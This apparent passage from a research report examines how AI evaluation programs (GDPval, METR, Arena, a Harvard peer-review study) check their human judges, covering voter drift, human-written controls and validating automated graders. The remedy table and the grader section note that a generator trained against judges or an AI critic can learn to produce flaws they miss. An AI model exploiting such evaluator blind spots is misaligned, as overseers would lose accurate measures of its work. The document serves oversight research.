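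People sometimes rely on AI when they shouldn't. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers relied on incomplete comments, and Goulas and colleagues' teachers relied on harsh scores. Neither experiment compared judges working alone with judges using an AI critic. A program planning to introduce a critic could make that comparison by testing its judges on outputs with known answers and showing the critic's comments to a randomly chosen half of them. Some of those comments should be wrong, and some flawed outputs should have no comment. Asking judges for a first verdict before showing them the critique would also encourage them to read the whole output.

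### When a machine should replace the judge

A machine should replace a judge when it can tell flawed outputs from sound ones better than the judge can, even when the judge has the machine's help. The program needs to test the machine and the assisted judge on outputs from the current generator for which the correct answers are known. Machines are already better than people at some tasks that involve judging whether something is AI-generated. In Li and colleagues' study, the best of 17 detectors was right 89.6% of the time and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, was right 84.1% of the time. After seeing examples, people reached 73.3% on everyday scenes and 64.5% on the others. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that the best AI models had overtaken young adults at spotting AI-generated portraits.

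But a machine can fail more abruptly than a person. One of the detectors, SAFE, detected 98.3% of the original AI images but only 0.9% of the same images after they had passed through social networks, when it labeled almost everything real. A program that replaces its human judges with a machine therefore has to retest the machine as often as it would have retested the judges.

Newer models aren't necessarily better substitutes for human judges when there is no clear right answer. Fable 5, the best model in Baig and colleagues' original test, scored 60%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*), two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

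A model that guessed on all 92 pairs of proposals would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's score was at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score could also be luck, or it could reflect consistent preferences that differ from the researchers'. The rerun does show that a program can't assume a more capable model will judge proposals the way its experts do.

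The findings are different when choices are scored by how well they work. On the research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), which uses this kind of scoring, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts. A program could reasonably let a model choose between experiments of that kind and have people decide questions such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

A model that replaces human judges may also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell sound methods from unsound ones, using 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. The models tended to be too optimistic. The answer key came from the conference reviewers' scores, so some of the apparent optimism could reflect harsh reviewers. But replacing strict human judges with a lenient model would raise a generator's score even if its output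 hadn't improved.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Showing judges some of the flaws they missed can help narrow down why they missed them. A judge who sees the problem at once was probably careless, rushed or no longer expecting to find anything. A judge who needs a short explanation but then finds similar flaws elsewhere didn't know what to look for. If the judge can't follow the explanation, more practice of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the task needs a better-qualified person or a machine.

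| Cause of decline | Most promising remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar cue has disappeared | A short lesson on the new generator's flaws | Judges may need a new lesson for every generator |
| The remaining flaws are subtler | More time, more expert judges, or an AI critic whose claims the judge can check | The critic may miss the same flaws |
| Flaws have become rare | Planted errors, and rewards for catching flaws instead of for overall accuracy | Similar measures have often failed in face matching |
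| Judges misread or overlook things | Independent verdicts from two judges, followed by discussion | Judging costs twice as much, and shared blind spots remain |
| Training has optimized the generator against the judge | Mechanical checks, and judges whose verdicts developers never use for training | Mechanical checks cover little of the work, and separate judges may share the original judges' weaknesses |

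The first remedy has the strongest evidence, though that evidence comes from studies of faces. The last has the weakest, because nobody has tested whether excluding some judges' verdicts from the generator's training preserves those judges' accuracy. An AI critic wouldn't stop the generator from learning to produce flaws that judges miss if developers also trained the generator on the critic's verdicts, since it could then learn to produce flaws that the critic misses too.

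## What do AI evaluation programs now check about their human judges?

Four well-known evaluations of AI output hide the source of each item from their judges, but they collect different amounts of information about the judges. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses experts from each occupation as judges. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, asked programmers to review AI-written code. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets the public vote on AI answers. King and Worthington, at Harvard, asked former journal editors to compare AI and human peer reviews.

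### What the judges know

Patwardhan and colleagues required experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz before joining the GDPval project. Three experts graded each piece of a model's work.

In METR's study *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). They knew that human-written patches were mixed in, but not which ones they were. METR notes that they could have guessed from the style or recognized human patches that their projects had already adopted.

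Anyone can vote on Arena. A visitor asks a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models don't count towards the rankings. Arena reports that the site has more than 10 million users a month and has collected over 82 million votes.

King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers for which well-paid experts had written 134 reviews. Another AI model judged all the pairs of human and AI reviews, and three former editors each judged ten random pairs, as Dolan describes. According to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), the editors didn't know that an AI had written one review in each pair. King and Worthington hid more from their judges than METR did, since judges who don't know that AI is involved have no reason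 to look for it.

The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. If the 30 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 69% to 96%, but only three editors gave them, and others might have different tastes.

Two further checks make the result more convincing. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, so writing style alone doesn't explain it. Incorrect claims were also about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones. Other programs that rely on preferences could use both checks.

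### Human-written controls

METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They had been told that every patch had passed an automatic test, but they couldn't run the usual tests themselves, and they may have applied stricter standards than the projects did originally. They rated about 85% of the human patches, including most of the ones they rejected, as at least 80% of the way to acceptance.

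These controls measure how often the maintainers reject work that was once good enough. Without them, a reader might blame the AI for every rejection. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test's.

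Dividing by 68% is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction for judges' errors. It is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the adjusted score would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

METR also has a little evidence on that error. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 programming problems. All 31 had failed the automatic test, and the maintainers accepted a patch for only one problem. If they didn't know about the failures, this suggests they rarely accept bad code. But METR didn't choose the patches at random, and 1 in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

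The 68% figure comes from only 47 control patches, so its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR says its published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

An evaluation of legal memos or treatment plans could use the same method by mixing in human work that has already passed a careful review. This would measure how often judges flag flaws that aren't there. To measure how often they catch real flaws, the program would also need work with known flaws.

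### How much agreement proves

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two graders picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, two experts are therefore more likely to disagree, and one expert's verdict becomes weaker evidence.

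OpenAI also asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. OpenAI rechecked only the losses, so this result doesn't show how many of GPT-5's wins were also doubtful.

Arena handles disagreement partly by collecting many votes. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. For two evenly matched models, 1,000 independent votes would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. More votes reduce random error, but not errors that voters share, such as a tendency to favor confident answers.

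*Ideation Arena* (2026), a comparison of AI-generated research ideas, shows that a ranking can be stable even when judges often disagree. Its 105 researchers agreed on the better idea only 56.8% of the time, yet rankings based on random halves of the panel had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. The panel was evidently large enough to average out individual differences.

Some voting sites also check the votes themselves:

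- **Reading time.** *RSI Arena* (2026) counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed its checks. This removes careless votes, but not those of people who read everything and miss the flaw.
- **Expert review.** For *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site for comparing AI-written programs, two experienced programmers judged 470 conversations again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The voters were therefore about as close to the experts as the experts were to each other.
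- **Consistency.** *SciArena* (2025), which compares AI answers to questions about scientific literature, measured whether its annotators' own judgments stayed stable over time.

Arena had a check like *BigCodeArena*'s in its early days. *Testing the Testers* (2025) reports that ordinary voters and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time when the site had about 240,000 votes. Arena now has more than 300 times as many votes, and the models are much better, so the old figure is weak evidence of how often today's voters would agree with experts.

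A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small AI judges score each of 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34. A person who always overlooks the same kind of flaw could have the same problem.

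### Voters who became harder to please

Arena's votes provide the best evidence of how judges change as AI systems improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, so changes in the votes were unlikely to come from changes in the models.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

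Voters' preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 points a month. This looks more like voters changing their threshold for calling an answer bad than losing their ability to tell answers apart. Chen and colleagues note that voters might instead have read more closely and noticed more flaws, a possibility that can't be ruled out from the votes.

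The change was not just a matter of new people joining. Voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher themselves, by 1.9 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. (The researchers identified voters by a code based on their internet address, so one "voter" could be several people sharing a network.)

Harder questions could also explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, and the data didn't include the questions' text, so this can't be ruled out. The rise persisted after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, topic and several measures of difficulty, but these could miss subtler changes. The models' answers also changed, with only 8 of 40 supposedly fixed models keeping a steady answer length. Answers by one version of Llama 3 grew by nearly 6% a month, perhaps because people asked different questions or because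 the site ran the model differently. Still, "both are bad" votes also rose for the models with steady answer lengths, so harsher judging is the most likely main cause.

The drift would mislead anyone who used "both are bad" votes to track progress. Their share across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, but Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of that period would have scored about 78% against one from the beginning, counting a tie as half a win.

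Old models can serve as anchors to correct for this. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, a model's average monthly rise shrank from 1.4 points to 0.2. A site can make this correction only if it keeps old models in use. Arena's policy allows it to retire a model when a newer one in the same series arrives, which gives visitors better answers but removes the anchors.

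Steady preferences between old models also don't show that voters can judge new ones. Arena adds models quickly, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions on October 22, 23 and 24, 2026. Some developers can also adapt their models to the voters, because Arena lets them test unreleased models on the site and gives them the conversations to help improve those models.

METR looked for drift on a smaller scale. The maintainers in its study reviewed several patches for the same problem in successive rounds, and their acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per round after adjusting for the model and the problem. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to +9 points, so METR found no sign of drift but couldn't rule out substantial drift. METR also warns that maintainers' standards may change as AI writes more of the code they see.

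### How judges' errors spread to automated graders

Programs often use people's verdicts to decide whether an automated grader is good enough to replace those people. If the people miss a kind of flaw, the program may choose a grader that misses it too. A mistake that would affect one verdict if a person made it can then affect every verdict the grader gives.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and human judges catch 30 of them but also wrongly flag 19 sound outputs. A perfect grader would flag all 50 flawed outputs. Because the program would compare the grader's flags with the judges' 49, the grader would appear to catch only 30 of 49 flawed outputs (61%) and to raise 20 false alarms. A grader that copied the judges exactly would get a perfect score while missing 20 of the 50 flawed outputs.

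Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a more careful way to make this decision. At least three people and the AI model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does well enough in the comparisons with at least half the people. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested.

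The test is useful because it needs no ground truth and measures the model against a realistic standard, how well another person would have done. It also produces a yes-or-no result, whereas a program that measures only agreement has to decide how much agreement is enough.

But the test can't detect a mistake that all the people make. Suppose three people label 100 outputs, all miss the same 30 subtle flaws, and label the other 70 outputs correctly. A model that makes the same 30 mistakes matches the group every time and passes. A model that labels all 100 correctly matches the group only 70% of the time, while each person matches the other two every time. The better model would fail unless the allowance for its lower cost were more than 30 percentage points.

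Close agreement among the human judges doesn't remove this risk. The nine people in Tiwari's study agreed very closely (average correlation 0.97), so their random errors probably don't explain the AI judges' low scores. But they were rating answers from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model, and might agree much less about answers from a modern one.

GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. The grader and the experts agreed less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that AI models often favor their own output. But the experts also agreed less with one another about better models, so their verdicts are least useful for validating a grader on the models that matter most.

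Planting known errors among the items used to validate a grader would reduce these risks, and would test the people and the grader together.

### Checks from outside

OpenAI and METR each chose their own judges and carried out the checks they published. Arena released enough of its voting data for university researchers to discover that its voters had become harsher. The other programs could invite similar outside scrutiny by releasing individual verdicts with anonymous codes for the judges.

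The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organizations that run proficiency tests, such as those that forensic laboratories buy. Among other things, the organizations must be impartial and use test items similar enough for a fair comparison. AI developers could apply the same principles to a shared test of judges. The test could be run by a standards agency such as NIST in the United States, or by the national AI safety and security institutes that already test models together. The organizer would have to add new items for each major model.

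The table compares the four programs with the Houston crime laboratory that hides tests in ordinary casework. A program may still make a check that the table marks "None described."

| Program | Judges | What they don't know | Items with known answers | Published result | Evidence of change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Who or what did the work | None described | 71% agreement | Agreement was lower for better models |
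| METR | Four software maintainers | Who or what wrote the patch | 47 human patches that projects had accepted | 68% of those patches accepted | No clear drift between rounds |
| Arena | The public | Which models wrote the answers | None described | 72–83% agreement with experts, on early votes | Voters became harsher |
| Harvard peer reviews | Three former editors | That AI wrote any of the reviews | None described | AI review preferred in 26 of 30 pairs | None described |
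| Houston crime laboratory | Forensic analysts | Which cases are tests | Invented cases with known answers | All 901 completed tests satisfactory, 2015–2018 | Regular tests, with a goal of 29 a month in 2025 |
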